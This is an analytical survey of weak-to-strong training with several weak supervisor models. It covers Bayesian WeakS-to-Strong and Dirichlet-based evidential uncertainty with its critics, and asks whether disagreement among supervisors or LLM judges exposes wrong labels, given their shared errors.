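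The KL term determines the Dirichlet's strength. The penalty grows with every parameter above 1, so among Dirichlets with the same mean, the weakest has the smallest penalty. If the pooled label for yes is 0.8, the average penalty is 2.32 for parameters of 80 and 20, 0.40 for 8 and 2, and 0.13 for 4 and 1. The parameters stop shrinking when the smaller one reaches 1.

When c is small, the mean stays at the pooled label. If Q is the pooled probability of the favoured answer, the best parameters are then Q / (1 − Q) and 1, which gives a strength of 1 / (1 − Q). That is 2.3 for a pooled label of 0.57, 5 for 0.8 and 10 for 0.9. Because the strength is a function of the mean, it adds no information beyond the mean.

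A larger coefficient c on the KL term also moves the mean, which makes the student less confident. With c at 1, a pooled label of 0.7 leads to Dirichlet parameters of 1.5 and 1, so the student gives the favoured answer a probability of only 0.6.

The size of the KL term for a given answer doesn't depend on which supervisor supplied the label. The labels therefore affect the loss only through their average, Q, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 lead to the same Dirichlet as three scores of 0.57. The student's own answer, h, changes the effective label to (1 − γ)Q + γh, as it does when the baseline uses the confidence loss. The Bayesian method thus treats disagreement the same way as plain averaging, but differs in the KL term and perhaps in how the network converts its raw scores into parameters.

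### A likelihood that does use agreement

The separate losses cause this result. A different likelihood would treat all the labels on a question as draws from one shared set of probabilities. The first label is then yes with probability α_yes / α_0. If it is yes, the second is yes with probability (α_yes + 1) / (α_0 + 1), because the first label is evidence about the question and adds 1 to the parameter of its answer. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability:

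P(yes, yes) = α_yes (α_yes + 1) / [α_0 (α_0 + 1)]

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood for two labels, and further labels extend the product in the same way. It depends on the size of the parameters as well as their ratio, so the data can determine the strength.

Suppose that the student cannot tell a group of questions apart, and that each of two supervisors labels half of them yes and half no, so the average label is 0.5. If both Dirichlet parameters equal α, the predicted share of questions on which the supervisors agree is (α + 1) / (2α + 1). If they agree on 60%, the best-fitting parameters are 2 and 2, a strength of 4. If they agree on 75%, the best-fitting parameters are 0.5 and 0.5, a strength of 1. If they agree on 50%, as two coin flips would, the best strength is infinite. Using a separate loss for each supervisor's label gives the same Dirichlet in all three cases.

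If the supervisors usually agree on questions that the student cannot tell apart, each question probably has a definite answer that the student does not know. This is epistemic uncertainty, so more agreement lowers the strength. If their labels look like coin flips even on the same question, the question itself is disputed, and the student can be sure of the 50–50 split. The joint likelihood could therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which was the reason for using a Dirichlet.

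This only works with more than one label per question, because with a single label the joint likelihood reduces to α_k / α_0. It also assumes that the supervisors' labels are independent draws once the question's probabilities are fixed. Supervisors that share errors agree more often than this assumption implies, so the method would treat their shared mistakes as definite answers.

### Carrying confidence between tokenizers

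On a yes-or-no question, the supervisor and the student choose from the same two answers. But when models generate text, they produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split words differently. A supervisor may therefore assign probability to a token that isn't in the student's vocabulary. Cui and colleagues use whole words to translate between the two vocabularies, in three steps.

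1. They multiply the supervisor's probabilities for the tokens in a word. If the supervisor writes a word as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.72.
2. They divide that probability among the student's tokens for the same word, so that the product is still 0.72. The student's own confidence sets the shares. If its highest probability is C_1 when it predicts the first token and C_2 when it predicts the second, the first token receives a share e^(−C_1) / (e^(−C_1) + e^(−C_2)) of the word's log-probability. With C_1 = 0.9 and C_2 = 0.5, the two tokens get target probabilities of 0.88 and 0.82. The token about which the student is less confident gets the lower target.
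3. They spread the remaining probability over all the other tokens in proportion to the student's current predictions. The first token's target of 0.88 leaves 0.12 to share out. If the student rates one alternative three times as likely as another, the first gets three times as much of it.

Each token gets a soft label that combines the supervisor's confidence in the word with the student's estimates of which alternatives are plausible. The Dirichlet now has a parameter for every token in the vocabulary, which makes the KL penalty very large. Cui and colleagues scale the penalty down to match the other part of the loss and clamp extreme values.

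In an ablation on text generation, hard labels gave a PGR of −0.145. Adding the probabilities of the target tokens raised it to 0.453, and spreading the remaining probability over the other tokens raised it to 0.668.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

The main classification experiment used SciQ, a set of crowdsourced science questions with four options each. Cui and colleagues converted these into a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer is correct. They trained the supervisors on 5,000 examples, had them label another 5,000, and used 1,000 for testing. The five supervisors (GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama) have 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, and their accuracies ranged from 0.685 to 0.731. The student, Qwen-7B, reached an accuracy of 0.898 when trained on ground truth.

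The table gives each student's average accuracy over three training runs with different random seeds. "Best single supervisor" means the most accurate student that learned from one supervisor alone.

| Training labels | Five supervisors, no confidence loss | Five supervisors, confidence loss | Three supervisors, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.841 |
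| Averaged losses | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.825 |
| Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong | 0.831 | 0.866 | 0.850 |

Without the confidence loss, the three ways of combining labels perform equally well, and none beats the best single supervisor. The tie between the Bayesian method and averaging is roughly what the derivation predicts, since both train the student's mean on the same pooled label. FlyingSquid's estimates of the supervisors' accuracies gave it no advantage here.

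With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than averaging. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points for both, and Cui and colleagues report that the Bayesian method was better with every seed. The gap is probably real, although there were only three runs. PGR was 0.828 for the Bayesian method, 0.754 for averaging and 0.714 for the best single supervisor.

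The gap was larger on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require common sense. Cui and colleagues used three weaker supervisors there, with accuracies of about 0.65. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method reached 0.760, compared with 0.706 for FlyingSquid and 0.731 for the best single supervisor. Without it, the results were again close, at 0.691 for averaging, 0.699 for FlyingSquid and 0.694 for the Bayesian method.

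Cui and colleagues attribute the gain to the method's tolerance of a faulty supervisor, which they say comes from estimating a distribution from the labels and learning patterns across the whole dataset. The loss does not support the first of these reasons, because it contains no information about how the labels are spread around their average. The KL term is the more likely cause. It limits the student's confidence, which may give the weak labels more time to correct the student's answers before they become fixed. This would be consistent with the gain appearing only when the method is combined with the confidence loss. The paper's ablations do not vary the KL coefficient, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

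The supervisors also complemented one another less than the paper suggests. Any two of them agreed on about 75% of test questions, which Cui and colleagues interpret as low consistency and therefore good complementarity. But two supervisors with the average accuracy of 0.71 and independent errors would agree on only 59% of questions. An agreement rate of 75% implies an error correlation of about 0.39. By the formula for equally correlated supervisors, the five are equivalent to about two independent ones.

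### Results on text generation

The generation task was slot filling, in which a model extracts specified items from a sentence. For example, given "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", it should return the time, "3 and 45 pm". The sentences came from SLURP, a set of commands to a home assistant, and the student was Llama-2-7B. The score, SLU-F1, gives partial credit for nearly right answers. The supervisors scored 0.651 to 0.680, and the student scored 0.748 when trained on ground truth.

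With five supervisors and the confidence loss, the Bayesian method scored 0.721 and averaging scored 0.694. Without the confidence loss, averaging scored 0.716. The best scores of the two methods therefore differ by 0.005, which is less than the standard deviations across seeds (0.013 and 0.010), so this experiment gives no good reason to prefer the Bayesian method. It does suggest that the Bayesian method is less sensitive to the confidence loss, which lowered the score of averaging by 0.022 and raised the Bayesian score slightly.

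The differences look larger in PGR (0.668 against 0.606) because the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling is small. The Bayesian method's PGR had a standard deviation of 0.166.

Cui and colleagues also tested joint decoding, which selects one target text before training. Each supervisor proposes five outputs, all the supervisors score every proposal, and the student trains on the one with the highest weighted score. This did about as well as averaging with three supervisors, at 0.703, but fell to 0.671 with five. The drop came from one supervisor, TinyLlama, and mostly from its scoring, since the result recovered to 0.706 when TinyLlama proposed outputs but did not score them.

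A final round of training used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred output more likely and a rejected one less likely. The student wrote several outputs for each input, the supervisors scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs became the preferred and rejected examples. All three students improved, but the average score rose only from 0.721 to 0.724.

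### How much should each supervisor count?

The researcher chooses the weights w_i. On the classification tasks, Cui and colleagues gave every supervisor the same weight. On slot filling, they compared three weighting schemes, all with the Bayesian method and the confidence loss.

| Weights | SLU-F1 | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all supervisors | 0.715 | 0.589 |
| Fixed, different for each supervisor | 0.721 | 0.668 |
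| Each supervisor's confidence on each example | 0.687 | 0.241 |

The third scheme is the obvious way to let confident supervisors prevail, but it performed much the worst. Cui and colleagues suggest that it is redundant, because the student can already infer each label's reliability from the token probabilities. Redundancy would explain why the scheme brought no gain, but not why PGR fell by more than half. Double counting explains the drop better, because a confident supervisor already provides a sharper label and the scheme then gives that label more weight. If the supervisor's confidence is misplaced, its mistakes are counted twice.

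Cui and colleagues say that they chose the fixed weights according to the performance of the weak models, but the weights do not follow the supervisors' own scores. BLOOM-1B1, the weakest supervisor on this task, has a weight of 0.3, while TinyLlama, the second best, has 0.1. The weights do have the same ranking as the PGR of the students that each supervisor trained alone with the confidence loss. If Cui and colleagues chose the weights on that basis, they needed ground truth on the task that the student was supposed to learn without it, and the equal-weight result is the fairer estimate of what the method can do. The gain from fixed weights is only 0.006 in SLU-F1 in any case.

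All of these results are accuracy, SLU-F1 or PGR scores. The paper presents the method as a way to estimate confidence, but it reports no calibration measure for the student and does not test whether the Dirichlet strength is lower on questions that the student gets wrong.

### The case against evidential uncertainty

Researchers questioned the strength of these Dirichlets well before anyone used them for weak-to-strong training. Their objection applies to evidential deep learning in general, including when each example has one label and there is no disagreement to model.

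A training label is a draw from the true probabilities of the answers, so those probabilities can be estimated from many labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) note in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that there is no such draw from the distribution that represents the model's own ignorance, so a loss has no ground truth to compare that distribution with. The best a loss can do is reward the model for reporting its ignorance honestly, and they argue that the usual losses do not.

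Many evidential methods draw probabilities from the Dirichlet, compute the ordinary loss for each draw and average the results. For cross-entropy, that average is always at least as large as the loss at the mean, so concentrating the Dirichlet on one point minimizes the loss. In the main example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 4 tosses or 750 times in 1,000. The best Dirichlet is the same in both cases, infinitely concentrated at 0.75, so the model reports full certainty in that probability however little data it has seen.

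Cui and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For a yes label, it is 0.223 whether the parameters are 8 and 2 or 80 and 20. The loss in the coin example is 0.236 for the first pair and 0.224 for the second, so it is lower for the stronger Dirichlet.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that, with the kind of loss Cui and colleagues use, many different Dirichlets give the same predictions and the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine the strength. They also trained 40 small networks on the same 1,000 points, changing only the random starting weights, and the fitted parameters varied widely between networks. With the other kind of loss, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as the coin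 example would suggest.

Jürgens and colleagues also define a reference for judging the Dirichlets from evidential training. They drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary classifier on each, and recorded how much the predictions for a given input varied. That variation is a fair measure of the uncertainty that comes from having a finite training set. The Dirichlets differed substantially from this reference, most of all for inputs unlike any in the training data, and changing the weight on the KL term did not fix the mismatch.

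The KL term stabilizes training, but Jürgens and colleagues describe its effect as an "uncertainty budget". The researcher chooses the term's coefficient, and that choice fixes the total uncertainty that the model spreads over its training examples.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, make this exact for a large group of methods. If the true probability of answer k is η_k and the KL coefficient is λ, the parameters that minimize the loss are

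α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

The strength is therefore the number of possible answers plus 1/λ. On a yes-or-no question, it is 12 when λ is 0.1 and 102 when λ is 0.01. It is the same for every question and does not depend on the number of training examples. When Shen and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real data, test accuracy improved but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost flat.

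Shen and colleagues also say in a footnote that the proofs in the 2022 paper assign the wrong entropy to a distribution concentrated on one point. The coin argument does not use that step, and they agree with the broader conclusion.

Their formula does not apply directly to Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, which has a different likelihood term and penalizes only misleading evidence. But the strength that follows from its loss, 1 / (1 − Q) for a small KL coefficient, also fails to rise as the student sees more examples.

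### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Evidential methods do well on some tests of uncertainty, especially detecting inputs unlike the training data. Critics attribute this to the tests needing only a ranking. A detector works if unfamiliar inputs get lower strengths than familiar ones, even if the individual strengths are meaningless. Shen and colleagues show that evidential training is nearly the same as an existing detection method that gives each input a single score and pushes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs towards opposite ends of the scale.

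In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, a 2026 preprint, Liu, Gao and colleagues accept most of the criticism and defend a narrower claim. A full Bayesian treatment would consider many possible networks, and their differences would represent epistemic uncertainty. Evidential deep learning uses only one network, so it cannot measure those differences. On their account, the Dirichlet expresses distributional uncertainty, meaning how spread out the answer probabilities are for a given input according to that one network. They accept that this uncertainty need not vanish as the data grow.

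The parameters also have a Bayesian interpretation. If the starting belief is a Dirichlet with parameters α and n_k of the observed labels are class k, Bayes' rule gives new parameters α_k + n_k. For a yes-or-no question with a starting strength of 2, three labels raise the strength to 2 + 3 = 5, whether or not they agree. Evidential deep learning replaces the counts n_k with evidence that the network outputs, rather than counting observed labels. The Bayesian interpretation explains what these numbers would mean if they were right, but doesn't show that they are.

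Liu and colleagues compare the evidential uncertainty, which is inversely proportional to the Dirichlet's strength, with two standard measures of distributional uncertainty. All three rise and fall together on digit and object images, and rise as the images become more corrupted. The uncertainty of an ensemble of networks follows a different pattern. The agreement among the first three is weaker support than it appears, because the two standard measures come from the same Dirichlet, and Liu and colleagues prove that both are approximately proportional to one over its strength. The three would therefore agree whether or not the strength is informative.

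The results on detecting unfamiliar data are more substantial. This version adjusts the strength of the prior and of the evidence during training. Its uncertainty scored 92.6 out of 100 at telling the object images it was trained on from photographs of house numbers, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method. The standard deviation across runs was 6.0. With another set of object images as the unfamiliar data, it scored lower, at 85.4 against 87.7.

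Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, study a fault in training rather than the validity of the uncertainty. Since evidence cannot be negative, the network needs a function that converts its raw scores to values of zero or more. They prove that the slope of the usual functions approaches zero as the evidence does, so the network stops learning from an example when it has no evidence for any answer. One common design reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, far below an ordinary classifier. To fix this, they add a training term that encourages evidence for the correct answer.

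This fault could matter when weak supervisors disagree. If the pooled label is near 0.5, the KL term in Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong favours setting both parameters close to 1, which represents almost no evidence for either answer. The student would then learn least from the examples that split its supervisors. The extra term would not help much, because it requires knowing which answer is correct.

Shen and colleagues propose a more basic change, in which the Dirichlet represents how much the predictions of actual models vary. They train several ordinary models on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to output a Dirichlet under which all those models' predictions are probable. The closer together the models' probabilities for an input are, the stronger the best Dirichlet is. In tests on images, this method and an older one that uses an ordinary ensemble detected unfamiliar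 inputs and wrong answers better than the standard evidential methods, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. The drawback is that the method requires training all the extra models.

Weak-to-strong training with several supervisors already involves running several models. Their probabilities can be used to fit a Dirichlet with the same mean and variance. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give it a strength of about 2. Scores of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.51 have the same average but agree more closely, and give a strength of about 120. The loss that Cui and colleagues use does not distinguish between the two cases.

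Agreement raises the strength in this method but lowered it in the Dirichlet-multinomial example, because the two make different assumptions. This method treats each supervisor's score as a direct estimate of the question's probability, so close scores mean the probability is known more precisely. In the Dirichlet-multinomial example, each label was one noisy vote, and the strength described what the student knew before seeing the votes. Fitting the scores is simpler, but it treats any agreement as evidence that the scores are accurate. Three supervisors that learned the same misconception will give nearly the same score, and the student would learn a strong Dirichlet around a wrong answer.

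## Does disagreement show which labels are wrong?

A pooled label of 0.5 can come from supervisors that are all unsure or from confident supervisors that contradict one another. A researcher who keeps the separate predictions can measure the disagreement and use it to guess which labels are wrong. In tests on language models, this works better than chance, and on some tasks it works better than using one model's own confidence. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every supervisor makes, and language models make many of the same mistakes.

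### Measuring disagreement

The vote split is the share of supervisors whose answers differ from the most common one. It ignores confidence, so supervisors that give probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while supervisors that give 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing.

The variance of the probabilities is the average squared distance between each supervisor's probability and the linear pool, so it takes confidence into account. It has no effect on training when a researcher averages the supervisors' squared-error losses.

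Entropy distinguishes supervisors that are unsure from supervisors that conflict. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The entropy of the linear pool Q is the total entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the n supervisors' own predictions leaves the mutual information:

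MI = H(Q) − (1/n) Σ H(q_i)

Mutual information measures how much knowing which supervisor will answer helps to predict the answer. It is zero when all the supervisors give the same probabilities. The table compares two groups of supervisors, each with an average probability of 0.5.

| Measure | All say 0.5 | Half say 0.95, half say 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote split | No clear vote | 50–50 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.20 |
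| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the supervisors | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.71 bits |

Researchers often treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. This is safe only if the supervisors are calibrated. If they guess confidently on a question that has no settled answer, the average entropy is low and the mutual information is high, although the uncertainty comes from the question.

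### What a second supervisor can catch

If a yes-or-no question has one right answer and two supervisors disagree, exactly one is wrong. How many errors their disagreements expose depends on how often both are wrong on the same question.

The five supervisors in Cui and colleagues' science experiment were right about 71% of the time, and any two of them agreed on about 75% of the questions. These figures imply that, in a typical pair, both supervisors are right on 58.5% of the questions, both are wrong on 16.5%, and they disagree on 25%. Each supervisor is wrong on 29% of the questions, and the other is right on 12.5 percentage points of that 29, so disagreement catches 43% of its errors. If their errors were independent, it would catch 71%.

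Disagreement only partly shows which labels are wrong. Half of a supervisor's disputed labels are right, and 22% of the labels both supervisors agree on are wrong.

The usual score for such a signal is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. For this pair of supervisors, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.63.

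Question format also affects whether disagreement exposes errors. Two supervisors that both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly always agree, but with four options they may choose different wrong answers, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. Weak-to-strong experiments that convert multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones lose this evidence.

### Tests on language models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model can detect the first one's confident mistakes. One model, the generator, answers a question. Another, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, and the researchers record the probability that it gives to each token of the answer. Cross-model perplexity summarizes how surprising the verifier finds the answer:

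CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p_t]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the verifier's probability for token t. For a two-token answer, CMP is 1.1 if the verifier gives both tokens a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average entropy of the verifier's predictions at the same positions, so it measures how unsure the verifier is about the next token.

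The experiments used seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. CMP had a clear advantage on the exam questions in MMLU, with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the generator's own predictions. The difference was smaller on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, at 0.62 and 0.58. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, CME and the generator's entropy scored nearly the same, 0.74 and 0.73, when the models could read a supporting text. Without the text, the generator's entropy did best, at 0.78, compared with 0.75 for CMP.

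Disagreement between models can reveal errors that a model makes confidently. For one pair of models on MMLU, CMP was 154 times as high when only the generator was wrong as when both models were right, while the generator's entropy was almost the same in both cases.

A simpler signal did even better. Gorbett and Jana had the verifier write its own answer and checked whether that answer differed from the generator's. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points. For comparison, it includes semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers sampled from one model.

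| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Verifier's answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of one model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Gorbett and Jana prefer perplexity and entropy because these measures require much less computation. That advantage hardly matters with several weak supervisors, because each has to produce its own labels anyway.

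These results are probably optimistic for weak supervision, because the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair. A researcher with a much better verifier would use it to write the labels. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the two models' accuracies were one point apart, and the AUROC of CMP fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the generator's own entropy scored 0.85.

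Weak supervisors of similar strength are closer to the setup used by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They took five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers and tested them on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. They sampled several answers from each model and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. From these scores they calculated three quantities for each model:

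- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the group.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose two answers score 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they do not. A model that always gives the same answer, which the group gives 20% of the time, has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.8. A model that matches itself 40% of the time and the group 20% of the time also has a total uncertainty of 0.8, but only 0.2 of it is epistemic.

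Hamidieh and colleagues sorted the questions into thirds by aleatoric uncertainty. In the lowest third, epistemic uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap was also clear among the 5% of questions on which the models were most consistent. It shrank as aleatoric uncertainty rose, perhaps partly because of how the two measures are related. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed 1 minus aleatoric uncertainty, so it has little room to vary when a model's answers are often inconsistent.

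Disagreement between models was worse than self-consistency at identifying wrong answers on most of the tasks that Hamidieh and colleagues tested. They ranked the answers by uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain first and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off. Ranking by disagreement (epistemic uncertainty) gave a higher error rate than ranking by self-consistency (aleatoric uncertainty) on seven of the ten tasks, and ranking by the sum of the two gave the lowest on all ten. On TriviaQA, the error rates were 0.343 for disagreement, 0.254 for self-consistency and 0.208 for the sum. A researcher who uses disagreement to find bad labels should therefore also consider how unsure each supervisor is.

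### Why shared errors stay hidden

All these signals miss an error that the models share. Suppose that supervisor i's prediction is the true value t plus an error, and split the error into a part c that every supervisor shares and a part u_i of its own:

q_i = t + c + u_i

Subtracting supervisor j's prediction gives

q_i − q_j = u_i − u_j

The differences between supervisors' probabilities don't show whether an answer is right, because subtracting one probability from another cancels both the true label and any error the supervisors share. Suppose that three supervisors give an answer probabilities of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.51 of being right. Their errors are −0.38, −0.43 and −0.49 if the answer is right, and 0.62, 0.57 and 0.51 if it is wrong. The differences between the supervisors are the same in both cases.

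Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for a panel of J models that score replies. If the shared and individual errors are independent, with variances Var(c) and Var(u), then

expected disagreement = [(J − 1) / J] × Var(u)

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

A panel of judges that disagrees more can have a more accurate average. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1.25. In the first panel, a variance of 1 comes from error the judges share and 0.25 from individual error. The expected disagreement is 0.2, and the average score has an error variance of 1.05. In the second panel, all of the error is individual, so the expected disagreement is five times as high, at 1, but the average score has an error variance of only 0.25.

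Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any quantity to a reply's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. No statistical method can therefore identify the judges' shared error from the scores unless the researcher has an anchor or makes further assumptions.

If a researcher measures the judges' errors against an imperfect anchor, such as a stronger model's scores, the anchor's mistakes enter every judge's measured error and look like an error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the errors against two anchors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate model. If the anchors' mistakes are independent, they average out of the covariance between the two sets of measurements.

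*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested the cancellation argument by having six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then comparing the results with real surveys. Errors that all six models shared accounted for 58% of the variance in the models' errors. About two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so that portion cancels when a researcher compares two countries. Disagreement among the models had an AUROC of 0.87 for finding bad estimates of the difference between two countries, but only 0.71 for bad estimates of a single country's answers.

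He then used anchors from seven countries to estimate the shared error for each question, and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell by a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The models' disagreement did not indicate this error, and it stayed exactly the same after the correction because every model received the same one. Subtracting corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points.

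### How many errors do language models share?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. He then measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors. The average was 0.391, so the formula for equally correlated supervisors gives

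9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Nine judges are therefore worth about two independent ones, and the limit for any number of such judges is 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). Their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so if their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be 0.04. The effective number of votes does not predict the 51 either, since two independent judges with the average error rate of 32% would both be wrong on about 105 items. The formula for that number describes how much averaging reduces the variance of the error, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the judges are wrong together.

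Disagreement still helped show which labels were wrong. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, its majority vote was right 63.1% of the time. The disputed items therefore included about 250 of its 280 errors, but also about 430 of its correct labels. Discarding them would remove most of the wrong labels along with 60% of the right ones, and would leave 29 errors on unanimous items, where independent judges would have made almost none.

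The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. Other ways of combining the votes did not help much. The Dawid-Skene label model scored 70.7%, below the majority vote, and Kohli suggests that it estimates error rates poorly when the judges are strongly correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

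Other studies also find shared errors, but the amount varies with the task:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. Three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On two large collections of benchmark results, at least 97.5% of pairs did so more often than chance would predict. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.
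- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by up to 15 models. If the models' biases were independent, averaging 15 of them would make the typical bias 3.87 times smaller. In three of the paper's four analyses, averaging barely reduced it.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 problems, and four of these cases were genuine shared errors. One of these errors was on a problem about light absorbed in space. The correct answer was the cold gas between the stars, but all four models made the plausible association between the energy given and the standard hydrogen line and answered accordingly, so no vote among them could have exposed the error.

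### Does it help to choose less similar supervisors?

If shared errors are the problem, the obvious response is to choose supervisors that make different ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

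CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a typical pair of supervisors in Cui and colleagues' study, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.39, the same as their error correlation. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues compared 12 pairs of weak supervisors and stronger students on 15 tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since the correlation weakened to −0.35 when they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. That accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that the correlation does not show that dissimilarity causes the improvement.

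Goel and colleagues also looked for evidence that a student trained on weak labels learns things it would not have learned from ground truth. This student was right on 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on ground truth got wrong. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model would also differ on some questions.

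This experiment measured the similarity between a supervisor and its student, not between several supervisors. It may also be hard to choose supervisors that differ. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In Kohli's panel, choosing models from different developers made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, came from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

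Choosing supervisors by how often they agree with the majority is worse, because it rewards shared errors. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that disagreement with the consensus counts a model's private errors in full but subtracts the errors it shares with the consensus. Suppose the majority is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A supervisor that makes exactly the same 20 mistakes never disagrees with the majority. Another makes only 10 mistakes, all on questions that the majority got right, so it disagrees on 30: those 10 and the 20 that the majority got wrong. The second supervisor makes half as many errors but looks much less reliable. The paper reduces this problem by grouping models that rarely disagree and giving each group one vote, so that a large family of similar models cannot decide the consensus.

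Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, question whether similarity between the supervisors' errors is the right criterion. They analyse students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels. Such a student copies the errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. A supervisor with large errors may therefore be a better choice than a more accurate one if the student filters out the first supervisor's errors but copies the second's in full. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's squared error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

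Disagreement can't reveal which supervisor to prefer in this analysis either. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the same two supervisors make the same predictions on the same inputs, but the true answers differ. The best weights for the supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so the researcher needs anchors. The number of anchors needed depends mainly on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's internal representation. These proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear in its labels.

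### Wrong labels and questions with no settled answer

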